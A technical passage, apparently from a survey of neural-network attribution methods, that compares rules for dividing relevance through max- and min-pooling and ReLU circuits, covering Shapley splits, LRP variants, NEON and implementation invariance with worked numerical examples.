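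The proportional and max-take-most rules also respond differently to scaling and shifting the inputs. Multiplying both inputs by 10 leaves the proportional shares at 60 and 40 percent but raises the winner's max-take-most share from 73 percent to more than 99.99 percent. Adding 100 to both inputs makes the proportional shares almost equal but leaves the max-take-most shares unchanged. Anyone using max-take-most therefore has to match β to the typical size of the differences between activations.

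A single parameter can also adjust the split between winner-take-all, proportional and equal shares. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduces a temperature τ for weighted sums, which in effect raises each contribution to the power 1/τ before dividing the relevance proportionally. If contributions of 3 and 2 share a relevance of 3, they receive 1.8 and 1.2 at τ = 1, which is the proportional split, and 2.08 and 0.92 at τ = ½. The split approaches winner-take-all as τ approaches zero and equal shares as τ grows. The framework does not apply the temperature to max-pooling, where it still assigns all the relevance to the largest input.

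### When the winner changes

Suppose the first input stays at 3 while the second rises from 2.99 to 3.01. The output rises by only 0.01, but winner-take-all changes the scores from 3 and 0 to 0 and 3.01. The Shapley scores barely move, from 1.505 and 1.495 to 1.5 and 1.51. Proportional sharing, max-take-most and equal shares are also continuous where the two inputs are equal.

Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by the largest ratio of the change in scores, summed over the inputs, to the distance the input moved. For this step, the ratio is about 300 under winner-take-all and 1 under the Shapley split. The winner-take-all ratio grows without limit as the step across the tie shrinks. The tutorial recommends proportional sharing in pooling layers because it avoids such jumps, and advises preferring sum or average pooling to max-pooling when training a new network.

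*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) recommends the same change for RectGrad, a backward method that blocks weak signals with a threshold. The threshold makes the attribution maps rough, and proportional sharing in the max-pooling layers makes them smoother.

Whether credit should change continuously depends on what the user wants to know. If they want to know which patch of the image the unit passed on, an abrupt change is accurate, because the unit did switch from one patch to another. But to show what evidence was available, the rule should credit both of two strong alternatives, even when one is slightly stronger.

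### One maximum, several circuits

A network can also compute a maximum with ordinary ReLUs, and the z+ rule then divides credit differently for each circuit. The three circuits below all compute max(a, b) for non-negative inputs. The first row repeats the example from the first section, and the last is the circuit Montavon and colleagues use to illustrate continuity, without its redundant outer ReLU.

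| Circuit | z+ score of a = 3 | z+ score of b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| b + ReLU(a − b) | 1 | 2 |
| a + ReLU(b − a) | 3 | 0 |
| ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a) + ½ReLU(a + b) | 2 | 1 |

In the last circuit, the hidden units output 1, 0 and 5, so they contribute 0.5, 0 and 2.5 to the output. The 0.5 goes entirely to a, the only input that contributes positively to the first unit. The 2.5 splits into 1.5 for a and 1 for b. The totals are 2 for a and 1 for b. For any two non-negative inputs, the z+ rule gives the Shapley split on this circuit.

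The maximum can also be computed as the limit of increasingly sharp soft maxima, in which case max-take-most gives 3 and 0. So a smooth or fair-looking split may come from how someone wrote the maximum rather than from the rule. For all three ReLU circuits, gradient × input gives 3 and 0, while RevealCancel gives 2 and 1.

### Answers to DeepLIFT's open question

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* proposed the Shapley split as the answer, with a fast algorithm called Max SHAP. For non-negative inputs and a reference of zero, the split has a simple form. Sort the inputs from largest to smallest, a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ a_M, and set a_{M+1} = 0. Then

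φⱼ = Σₖ₌ⱼᴹ (aₖ − aₖ₊₁)/k

Each layer of the maximum's height is shared equally among the inputs that reach it.

Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. They told 52 people a story about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and earned $5. Under the Shapley split, the first two men share the first $4 equally and the first man keeps the last dollar, which gives $3, $2 and $0. Winner-take-all would give the first man all $5. People's answers agreed much more closely with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT's.

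The study supports the Shapley split as a description of how people share a reward. It is weaker evidence for using that split in pooling layers, because people may think the second man deserves something for his effort, and pixels have nothing equivalent to effort.

*DeepCSHAP* (Eilers and Jiang, 2024) later adapted the algorithm to networks that process complex numbers, such as those used for some medical scans and radar images. Complex numbers have no natural order, so these networks usually pool by passing on the number with the largest magnitude. After sorting, the new algorithm computes the Shapley split in a number of steps that grows with the square of the pool size. It cannot guarantee continuity, because the pooled output can jump when two numbers of equal magnitude but different phase change places as the largest.

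Fast Shapley algorithms have not replaced the simpler approach of crediting only inputs that attain a maximum. *ONNXExplainer* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) presents software that computes DeepLIFT-style attributions for deployed networks and uses this rule for max-pooling.

### The mirror rule for a minimum

Rules for a maximum have counterparts for a minimum, which acts as an AND. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, derived one for the soft minimum,

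minᵝ(a) = −(1/β)·log Σⱼ exp(−βaⱼ)

which approaches the ordinary minimum as β grows.

The derivation uses the same deep Taylor steps that lead to the z+ rule. It assumes that the relevance is R = p·(minᵝ(a) + θ), where p and θ are constants. Lowering every input by t lowers the soft minimum minᵝ(a) by exactly t, so the relevance falls linearly and reaches zero when t = minᵝ(a) + θ.

The derivative of the soft minimum with respect to aⱼ is exp(−βaⱼ)/Σᵢ exp(−βaᵢ), and it stays constant along that line. Multiplying it by p and by the distance t gives the min-take-most rule:

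Rⱼ = exp(−βaⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−βaᵢ) · R

The derivatives add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. Removing the minus signs from the exponents gives the max-take-most rule for a soft maximum. Both rules are smoothed versions of following the gradient.

If the relevance to divide is min(3, 2) = 2 and β = 1, the input of 3 gets 0.54 and the input of 2 gets 1.46. A very large β gives everything to the smaller input, as Rescale and integrated gradients do, while β = 0 gives each input 1, which is the Shapley split. Min-take-most gives most credit to the requirement that came closest to failing. This helps find the weak point of a conjunction, but like Rescale, it can leave the larger input with almost nothing.

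### Beating every rival cluster

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues needed this rule to explain clustering. The k-means algorithm assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre. Their method, NEON, rewrites this assignment as a neural network and then passes relevance back through the network.

Let oₖ be the squared distance from the point to the centre of cluster k. A soft version of k-means gives cluster c the probability P = exp(−βo_c)/Σₖ exp(−βoₖ). NEON explains the log-odds of membership, since P itself levels off near 1. Dividing P by 1 − P leaves only the rival clusters in the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

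f = log(P/(1 − P)) = β·minᵝ over k ≠ c of (oₖ − o_c)

A point belongs to a cluster if it is closer to that cluster than to every other cluster, so membership is a conjunction. The squared length of the point cancels in each margin oₖ − o_c, leaving a weighted sum of the features. The resulting network has one linear layer and one soft minimum.

Suppose a point has margins of 2 and 3 over two rivals, with β = 1. Its probability of membership is 0.84, and its log-odds are about 1.69. Min-take-most assigns 1.23 to the nearer rival's unit and 0.45 to the other. The linear layer then divides each amount among the features that separate the point from that rival.

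Kernel k-means, which can form irregularly shaped clusters, needs both min-pooling and max-pooling. In the rewritten network, every member of every rival cluster must be farther from the point than some member of the point's own cluster. NEON uses min-take-most for the minimum that represents "every" and max-take-most for the maximum that represents "some".

The researchers tested NEON on handwritten digits, with one cluster per digit. For a "3", the relevant pixels included two empty areas at the left edge, and filling them in would turn the digit into an "8". Tracing the relevance through each rival cluster separately gave more detail. For a "0", the relevance that passed through the "1" cluster formed a vertical bar, while the relevance through the "3" cluster highlighted a stroke at the top.

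In a pixel-flipping test, Kauffmann and colleagues found that NEON consistently beat squared gradients and gradient × input, but did worse than integrated gradients and a linear surrogate model. The latter two methods need a slow search for a nearby point where the evidence for the cluster is gone. The test also took its replacement pixels from that point, which gave those two methods an advantage.

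None of the competing methods used the same network with a different pooling rule, so the experiment supports NEON as a whole but doesn't show how much min-take-most contributed. A second experiment, on messages from 20 mailing lists, shows how NEON can help people interpret clusters. The learned clusters matched the original lists poorly, with a purity of 45 percent. But in two messages from different lists that shared a cluster, NEON highlighted "evidence" and related words such as "court" and "warrant", which made the grouping look reasonable.

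### Resembling any known example

Anomaly detection uses both kinds of logic for the same model. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon, 2018) studies the one-class support vector machine, which learns from normal data and keeps a weighted set of known examples. An input is normal if it resembles any of these examples and anomalous if it differs from all of them, so the paper treats normality as a soft maximum over similarities and abnormality as a soft minimum over distances.

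The normality score is Σⱼ sⱼ, where sⱼ is the weighted similarity to example j, and each example gets sⱼ as its relevance. For the common Gaussian kernel, the anomaly score is −log Σⱼ sⱼ, and the min-take-most rule divides it among the examples.

The two rules give each example the same share because the distance used in the soft minimum is hⱼ = −log sⱼ, so exp(−hⱼ) equals sⱼ. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the normality score of 0.8 splits into 0.6 and 0.2, and the anomaly score of 0.22 splits into 0.17 and 0.06, so the nearer example gets 75 percent of each score. This is another form of the logical link between AND and OR, since being unlike all of the examples is the same as not being like any of them.

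An explanation of normality stops at the known examples, because an input that coincides with one is at a peak of similarity, where no direction stands out. An explanation of an anomaly continues to the pixels, because an anomaly lies in some direction away from normal data. The method divides the anomaly's relevance among the pixels in proportion to their squared differences from each example.

In one test, normal images had a digit of one class on the left and a blank panel on the right. When the researchers replaced both panels with digits from other classes, the method assigned relevance to both sides. A simple Gaussian model of the pixels, used for comparison, assigned little relevance to the left panel. But that model also detected anomalies differently, so the difference in relevance can't be attributed to the split rule alone.

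A test by Kauffmann and colleagues on CIFAR-10 photographs comes closer to isolating the effect of the split rule. One of the methods they compared with min-take-most scored each pixel by its squared difference from the nearest example alone, which amounts to min-take-all. When they removed differences from the known examples in order of pixel relevance, the anomaly score fell faster under the min-take-most ranking for every kernel. This is direct evidence for sharing credit among near-ties, although the tested model was itself a soft minimum, which favours a soft rule.

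In high-dimensional data, min-take-most can stop being selective. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, 2020) applied the same kind of pooling rule to kernel density estimation, which scores an input by a soft minimum over its distances to all normal examples. On photographs of wood, the model's detection score was 94.7 out of 100, but the overlap between its explanations and the marked defects was only 32.1. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the wood's ordinary stripes.

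The researchers trace this to distances becoming almost equal in high dimensions. The soft minimum then approximates the distance to the average normal image, and the min-take-most shares become nearly equal. They blame the model for the mismatch with the marked defects. Their score alone could not be used to distinguish a bad model from a bad explanation, but the mathematical argument supports blaming the model in this case.

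### How local splits compound

When relevance passes through several units in sequence, the local shares multiply. VGG-16, for example, has five max-pooling layers with 2×2 windows. If we ignore the convolutions between them, splitting relevance equally within each window would leave 1/1024 of it on any one path, while winner-take-all would keep all of it on a single path.

Multiplication also makes the scores depend on grouping. Suppose A, B and C are all on. An equal split of a flat "A or B or C" gives each a third. If the network computes the same function as "(A or B) or C", an equal split at each "or" gives C ½ and A and B ¼ each. The table shows the same effect for three inputs of 3, 2 and 1.

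| Local rule | max(3, 2, 1) | max(max(3, 2), 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |
| Proportional | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 1.35, 0.9, 0.75 |
| Max-take-most, β = 1 | 2.00, 0.73, 0.27 | 1.93, 0.71, 0.36 |
| Equal shares | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 |
| Shapley value at each unit | 1.83, 0.83, 0.33 | 1.67, 0.83, 0.50 |

Only winner-take-all is unaffected here. Max-take-most would also be unaffected if the network computed soft maxima with the same stiffness throughout, because nesting soft maxima adds up the same exponentials. The small difference in the table arises because the units output ordinary maxima.

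Grouping also matters inside a single unit. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes Rescale as putting all of a unit's inputs in one group and RevealCancel as using two. More groups would bring the scores closer to the unit's exact Shapley values, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Local splits also give the wrong scores when alternatives share an input. In "(A and B) or (A and C)" with all three inputs on, an equal split gives each AND ½, and each AND gives half of that to each of its inputs. A receives ¼ from both branches, so A scores ½, while B and C score ¼ each. Rewriting the function as "A and (B or C)" gives the same scores.

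The Shapley values of A, B and C for the whole function are ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙. The inputs can be switched on in six orders. A completes the requirement in the four where B or C comes before it, B only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. Local splitting gives A too little because it treats the branches as independent alternatives, even though removing A would disable both.

Avoiding this error requires considering the whole network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) introduced DASP, which passes probability distributions through the network to approximate the Shapley values of the final output directly. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* calls DASP's reliance on matching means and variances at every layer a strong assumption, and notes that the original paper shows how to do this matching only for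 affine layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

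## Does any principle single out one split rule?

Examples can show where a split rule goes wrong, but a general principle could settle which rule to use. The best-known candidate is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed it in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. The two OR circuits are a simple test, because they give the same output for every non-negative input.

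### Equal functions, unequal scores

With both inputs on, the z+ rule gives the two circuits different scores.

| Circuit | x₁ | x₂ | Constant or bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The hidden unit in circuit A is off and passes no relevance down, while circuit B has an active unit that divides the relevance evenly. Someone who took these scores as facts about OR would conclude from circuit A that the inputs contributed nothing to the output, and from circuit B that they accounted for all of it.

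A rule that passes the test on one pair of circuits may fail it on another. The αβ rule with constants (2, 1) gives the inputs a score of 0 and the constant a score of 1 in both circuits, provided that units with only positive contributions pass down exactly what they received. But the same version fails on max(a, b) with a = 3 and b = 2, where it gives a and b scores of 2 and 1 if the network computes b + ReLU(a − b), and 3 and 0 if it computes a + ReLU(b − a).

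*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem in products, which transformers contain alongside weighted sums. The paper studies AttnLRP, a version of LRP that gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. Its example is the product x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where the output is 24.

| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
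|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 in both versions. Programmers face this choice of order in linear attention, which multiplies three matrices without the usual softmax between them, so either pair can be multiplied first. You et al. trained small linear-attention networks on handwritten digits and found that the LRP scores for the two orders were not fully correlated.

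ReLU networks have an exact counterpart, much like the nested ORs of the previous section. A three-input AND can consist of two two-input ANDs, in either of these arrangements:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1)

ReLU(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 1)

For inputs between 0 and 1, both arrangements compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). When all three inputs are 1, the z+ rule gives them scores of ¼, ¼ and ½ in the first arrangement and ½, ¼ and ¼ in the second. If a single unit computes the function, each input gets ⅓. Rescale with a zero reference gives the same scores as z+ in all three cases.

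No adjustment of the local split can give the three inputs equal relevance without giving up something else. Suppose a rule gives each input of a satisfied two-input AND a fraction c of the unit's relevance. An input that feeds the outer AND directly gets c, while an input that goes through the inner AND gets c². These are equal only if c is 0 or 1. With c = 0 the inputs get nothing, and c = 1 is gradient × input, which gives the inputs a total of three times the output and the biases a total of −2. A rule could give each input ⅓ by assigning two thirds of the relevance to the inner AND, but this split depends on how many inputs lie behind that unit, which can't be determined from one unit at a time.

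### What the invariant methods give up

Methods that use only the function's outputs or gradients are automatically invariant. In the product example, gradient × input and removing one input at a time both give each input 24, while integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero reference give each input 8. You and colleagues use removal as their standard of comparison partly because it is invariant, but it needs a run of the network for every input, and its scores here add up to 72 although the output is 24. Rescale is invariant in networks with one hidden layer, where it coincides with integrated gradients, but it can fail to be invariant with two, as in the nested AND example.

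Continuity is another plausible principle, and it favours different methods. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that LRP-0 scores can jump when a ReLU unit switches on, however small the change in the input, while z+ scores remain continuous. αβ scores are usually continuous too, but they can jump if the unit that switches on brings the next unit its first negative contribution. For example, in the function x₁ − ReLU(x₂ − 1) with x₁ = 3, raising x₂ from 1 to 1.01 makes the αβ scores jump, although the output falls only from 3 to 2.99.

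| Rule | x₁, x₂ and bias at x₂ = 1 | x₁, x₂ and bias at x₂ = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, −1.01, 1 |
| z+ | 3, 0, 0 | 2.99, 0, 0 |
| αβ with (2, 1) | 3, 0, 0 | 5.98, −5.98, 2.99 |

Integrated gradients are invariant but can also jump. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 3, they assign all the credit to x₂ when x₂ is just below 3 and all of it to x₁ when x₂ is just above 3. Exact Shapley values are invariant and don't jump, because they average differences between the network's outputs on a fixed set of on/off combinations of the inputs.

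| Method | Invariant | Continuous when a ReLU switches | Computation for n inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Yes | No | One backward pass |
| z+ | No | Yes | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | No | 20 to 300 gradients |
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ runs |

One can also reject invariance as a requirement. Circuits A and B must get the same scores if an attribution should explain the function they both compute, but their scores may differ if it should explain the computation. The inputs of circuit A work by switching off an inhibitor, and those of circuit B do not. *Playing the Network Backward* similarly describes Shapley methods as explaining the marginal contributions of inputs relative to a baseline, and backward rules as explaining how relevance moves through the network's internals.

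This defence works better for the OR circuits than for changes that nobody would call a different mechanism, such as multiplying a hidden unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100. The z+ and αβ rules give the same shares after this rescaling, but the ε rule does not. With ε = 1, a unit with activation 0.01 passes on about 1 percent of its gradient signal before the rescaling and 50 percent after it.

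### Individual and joint effects

One set of principles does single out a method. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng and colleagues, 2023) recalls the known result that only the Shapley value satisfies four axioms together:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total change in output.
- **Symmetry:** inputs with interchangeable effects get equal scores.
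- **Dummy:** an input that changes nothing gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores.

This result concerns whole functions, and applying the Shapley value at each unit can give a different answer. For the nested AND, it gives ¼, ¼ and ½, while the function's own Shapley values are ⅓ each. The axioms also depend only on whether each input is on or off. The inputs of min(3, 2) are therefore interchangeable, since the output is zero until both are on, and each gets 1. Integrated gradients also depend on the inputs' sizes along the path from the reference, so they can treat the 3 and the 2 differently.

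Deng and colleagues set out to compare many methods in common terms. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the reference and sort the terms by the inputs they contain. Terms with a single input j add up to its individual effect ψ(j). Terms that contain exactly the inputs in a set S add up to their joint effect J(S). They prove that fourteen methods, including LRP, DeepLIFT and Shapley rules, all have the form

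score of i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼψ(j) + Σ_S wᵢ_S J(S)

and differ mainly in the weights w.

Their example is a classifier that recognises a study room by the score 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is present (1) or absent (0). With all three present, the book has an individual effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2. The Shapley value gives the book 3 plus a third of the joint effect, or 3.67 in total. Removing the book lowers the score by 5, so a removal method gives the book 5, which includes the whole joint effect. It also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so the three attributions add up to 9, while the score is 5.

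Deng and colleagues then propose three requirements. An individual effect should go entirely to its own input, a joint effect should go only to the inputs that take part in it, and the shares of a joint effect should add up to the whole effect. Removal fails the last requirement. The z+ rule can fail the first. At x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0, OR circuit A outputs 0.3, which is entirely the individual effect of x₁, but z+ assigns none of it to x₁.

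Shapley values, integrated gradients and Rescale satisfy all three requirements but disagree with each other. For min(3, 2), the individual effects are zero and the joint effect is 2. Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign all of the joint effect to the inputs involved, but Shapley values divide it into 1 and 1, and integrated gradients into 0 and 2. For a smooth function such as x₁²x₂, integrated gradients divide the joint effect in proportion to the powers, two thirds to x₁ and one third to x₂, while Shapley values again divide it equally. The requirements rule out some methods but don't determine how to divide a joint effect, which is the main question for an AND.

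The Taylor series also fits ReLU networks poorly. The AND unit is flat around (0, 0), so all its derivatives there are zero and the series is zero everywhere. Deng and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the ReLU with the smooth approximation softplus, log(1 + exp(βz))/β. But the softplus series around the AND unit's reference pre-activation of −1 converges at +1 only if β is below about 1.8, and at those values the curve is still visibly rounded.

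The joint effects equal a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which requires only switching inputs on and off, so they do not depend on the series. For two inputs, the dividend is f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

### The gradient as a stopping game

*Playing the Network Backward* derives the gradient and the αβ rule from games that two opponents play from the output back to the inputs. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos had already proved that the value of such a game can equal the output of a ReLU network, and the newer paper links the players' moves to attribution.

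In the Stopping Game, the player whose turn it is at a unit either stops, which ends the game without further payoff, or continues. Continuing works as follows:

1. A positive bias pays the player in turn. A negative bias pays the opponent its absolute value.
2. Chance selects one of the units below, with probability proportional to the absolute weight of its connection.
3. If that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent.
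4. The sum of the unit's absolute weights multiplies all later payoffs, which offsets the division by that sum in step 2.

When the game ends at an input, the player whose turn it is scores if the input is positive, and the opponent scores if it is negative. Each player tries to finish as far ahead of the other as possible. Working up from the inputs shows that the value of continuing at a unit equals its pre-activation. The player therefore continues when the pre-activation is positive and stops when it is negative, which reproduces the ReLU.

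The example network from the first section has output weights of 2, 1 and 5, so the player moves to h₁ with probability 2/8, to h₂ with probability 1/8 and to h₃ with probability 5/8. At the input (2, 1), h₃ is inactive, so a player who reaches it stops there. The absolute weights into each of the other two units add up to 3, so every path to an input has a multiplier of 8·3 = 24.

| Path | Probability | Probability × 24 | Whose turn at the input |
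|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ to x₁ | 1/12 | 2 | Starting player |
| h₁ to x₂ | 1/6 | 4 | Starting player |
| h₂ to x₁ | 1/12 | 2 | Starting player |
| h₂ to x₂ | 1/24 | 1 | Opponent |

Subtracting the opponent's visits from the starting player's gives 4 for x₁ and 4 − 1 = 3 for x₂, which is the gradient. A path's sign is positive if it crosses an even number of negative weights and negative otherwise. The game thus describes the chain rule exactly, but gives no reason to prefer the gradient as an attribution.

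### The αβ rule as a routing game

The Routing Game lets the players choose where to go next. A player who continues moves to either the positive or the negative contributions, with probability ½ each, and the opponent takes over in the negative group. Whoever has the turn then chooses the probability pᵢ of moving to each contributor i to maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ log cᵢ + τ·H(p)

Here cᵢ is the size of the contribution, and H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are equal. The temperature τ sets how strongly the player prefers to spread out its choices. The player's best choice makes pᵢ proportional to cᵢ raised to the power 1/τ. This is the adjustable split from the previous section, which is proportional at τ = 1, sharper when τ < 1 and more even when τ > 1. The analysis then multiplies a path's weight by 2α each time the path enters a positive group and by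 2β each time it enters a negative one. Subtracting the two players' totals gives the αβ rule.

When τ ≠ 1, each player still uses the lower units' values from the game at τ = 1, because solving the whole game again would change the activations being explained. These settings therefore give adjustments of the αβ rule, not full equilibria of a new game.

Whoever sets up the game has several choices to make. The constants α and β do not affect the players' decisions, so z+ and (2, 1) follow from identical play and differ only in how the analysis weights the paths afterwards. The logarithm in the payoff does affect their decisions. If the payoff were cᵢ instead of log cᵢ, the best choice at τ = 1 would be proportional to exp(cᵢ), which is the max-take-most rule.

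The split at residual connections, where a network adds the outputs of two branches, is also a choice. The Routing Game sends half the relevance down each branch. Other splits would change the attributions but not the activations, and *Playing the Network Backward* calls the even split a convention. It describes its games as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities" and says the architecture alone does not determine a single game.

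The games are more useful for designing variants. The ε rule, for example, gives players the option of leaving the game for a payoff of log ε, which is attractive only where the contributions are weak. Another variant makes players risk-averse, so they avoid units whose values would vary widely if the input were noisy. Such changes have a clear meaning in the game, but experiments are needed to tell whether they improve attributions.

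### LRP as the flow closest to a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the LRP rules from an optimisation problem. A flow assigns an amount of relevance to every connection, and the problem is to find the best one:

1. Choose a reference value ρⱼₖ for each connection from unit j to unit k, such as its contribution aⱼwⱼₖ.
2. Turn the reference values at each unit into shares, Kⱼₖ = ρⱼₖ/Σⱼρⱼₖ.
3. Consider all flows that conserve relevance at every hidden unit and deliver the right total to the output.
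4. Among these, choose the flow whose shares are closest to K.

The measure of closeness is relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q) for two sets of shares p and q, which is zero only if p and q are identical. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that the problem has exactly one solution, with relative entropy zero, so the solution uses the reference shares themselves. Taking all contributions as the reference gives LRP-0, taking only the positive ones gives z+, and weighting positive and negative contributions separately gives αβ.

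A minimum of zero means that conservation never requires departing from the reference. Applying the shares K at each unit, starting at the output, always produces a conserving flow. The theorem therefore holds for nearly any reference, including the contributions' absolute values, which give the misleading rule that Bach and colleagues warned about. Gibaru and Nyiri say that the theorem neither selects a canonical reference nor guarantees faithfulness.

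LRP-0 also needs an extended definition of relative entropy because its shares can be negative. The extension compares the shares' absolute values and separately requires their signs to match. The original interpretation in terms of random paths through the network holds only for non-negative references, such as the one for z+.

The agreement with the Routing Game is weaker support for proportional sharing than it may seem, because both derivations solve the same local problem. At τ = 1, the player's objective equals log Σcᵢ minus the relative entropy between p and the proportional shares, so maximising the objective minimises the relative entropy.

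The optimisation corrects one defect of the αβ rule, which creates extra relevance at units with only positive contributions. Conservation excludes this, and the solution shares relevance proportionally at these units. But Gibaru and Nyiri also let α and β differ from unit to unit, for example so that more active units send more relevance to their positive contributions. Their principle therefore allows more rules than before.

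The path interpretation also shows which hidden units carry an input's relevance. In the example network, z+ gives x₁ a score of 4.96, of which 2.40 comes through h₁ and 2.56 through h₂. Gibaru and Nyiri computed the same breakdown for 200 photographs of cats and dogs in VGG-16. In the last convolutional layer, a median of 24 of the 512 channels carried half of the relevance that ended on the animal's head. They caution that these shares describe how relevance flows under the chosen rule and are not a causal test of the channels.

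### A new rule from the same principle

Comparing amounts instead of shares leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation. It selects the conserving flow closest to the whole forward flow, compared connection by connection. Matching the forward flow now conflicts with conservation, because a unit's incoming contributions rarely match its outgoing ones.

In the example that Gibaru and Nyiri give, an input of 1 feeds two hidden units with weights of 1, and the output is 4h₁ + h₂ = 5. The forward flow brings 1 into h₁ and takes 4 out. Let p and q be the relevance that passes through h₁ and h₂, with p + q = 5. Minimising the relative entropy over all four connections gives

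p²/(1·4) = q²/(1·1)

so p = 2q. The Sinkhorn rule therefore sends 3.33 through h₁ and 1.67 through h₂, while z+ sends 4 and 1. In larger networks, the rule multiplies each reference value by a factor that depends on the units at both ends of the connection. It finds these factors by repeated adjustment, like the Sinkhorn algorithm for optimal transport, the problem of moving mass between two distributions at the lowest cost.

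For the linear function 4x₁ + x₂, where each hidden unit has its own input of 1, the same calculation gives scores of 3.33 and 1.67, although the inputs clearly contribute 4 and 1. The scores also depend on the scale of the hidden units: multiplying h₁ by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 changes them to 4.29 and 0.71 without changing the function. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that the scores depend on how the network represents its computation. So although the new rule follows from a clear principle, it fails the weakest form of implementation invariance, which z+ satisfies.

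### Splitting the network into two monotone parts

Instead of changing the rule, Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, change the network it runs on. They start from the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

and use it to rewrite a trained ReLU network as the difference g − h of two networks with only non-negative weights. Raising an input to either network can never lower its output, so both are monotone. They are also convex, and nothing cancels inside them.

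Each unit of the original network becomes a pair of numbers, one in a positive stream and one in a negative stream, whose difference is the original activation. A positive weight keeps each number in its own stream, and a negative weight swaps them. If the totals arriving at a unit are P in the positive stream and N in the negative one, the unit passes on max(P, N) and N, respectively.

In OR circuit A with both inputs on, the hidden unit has P = 1 from the constant and N = 2 from the inputs, so it passes on 2 in both the positive and negative streams. Their difference is zero, the unit's original activation, but the pair still contains the inputs' total of 2. The output subtracts this unit, which swaps the streams, so the positive stream ends at 1 + 2 = 3 and the negative one at 2. SplitLRP, the accompanying version of LRP, starts from the 3 and gives 1 to each input and 1 to the constant.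 It gives the same scores in circuit B.

A rule that follows only non-negative contributions can therefore credit inputs that work by switching off an inhibitor. The Stopping Game similarly sorts paths by sign, but it sets both numbers to zero at an inactive unit, so the inputs of circuit A still get no credit.

The drawback is that SplitLRP's scores add up to 3 when the output is 1. This total also depends on how the network is wired. For max(3, 2), the positive stream ends at 5 if the network computes b + ReLU(a − b) and at 6 if it computes a + ReLU(b − a). The agreement on the OR circuits is therefore another case of a rule passing on one pair of circuits.

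The decomposition is not unique either, since adding the same function to g and h leaves their difference unchanged. For example, an input of 1 can enter as 1 − 0 or as 3 − 2. Zimmermann and Loho use this freedom to shift activations that would otherwise grow too large. Their gradient-based methods also have a setting that moves between the gradients of the split network and a multiple of the original gradient, and they choose its value by testing. The decomposition recovers information that the original activations had lost, but it does not determine how much credit to give that information.

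### Do impossibility results settle the matter?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), discussed in the first section, limits what scores can predict about changed inputs, but it does not rule out a best split rule. The limits apply only to methods whose scores add up to the change from a reference output and that treat non-interacting features separately. Among the split rules, Rescale meets both conditions in networks with one hidden layer.

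The z+ rule meets neither condition in general. In circuit A, its input scores sum to 0 although the output has risen by 1 from the reference (0, 0). For the function 3x₁ − x₂ at (1, 1), it gives x₁ the whole output of 2. Raising x₂ to 2 lowers the score of x₁ to 1, even though the two inputs do not interact. Falling outside the theorem does not show that the rule is reliable here, since it gives both inputs of a satisfied OR a score of zero, which poorly predicts the effect of removing them.

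Within one linear region, a ReLU network's formula has a slope for each input and a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that a map with one number per input cannot, in general, contain enough information to recover the output if the map stays the same throughout the region. This result limits the plain gradient but not the split rules, which use activations that vary within the region.

The nested AND gives a more relevant limit, derived in a few lines of algebra. A rule cannot be implementation-invariant if it handles one unit at a time, treats equal contributions equally and divides the whole output of a satisfied AND between its inputs. Giving up the first property allows integrated gradients or Shapley values. Giving up the third, by letting a negative bias offset larger input scores, allows gradient × input. Keeping all three means accepting scores that depend on how the network is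 wired, and still leaves a choice between z+, Rescale and RevealCancel.

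## Do modified backward rules still describe the trained network?

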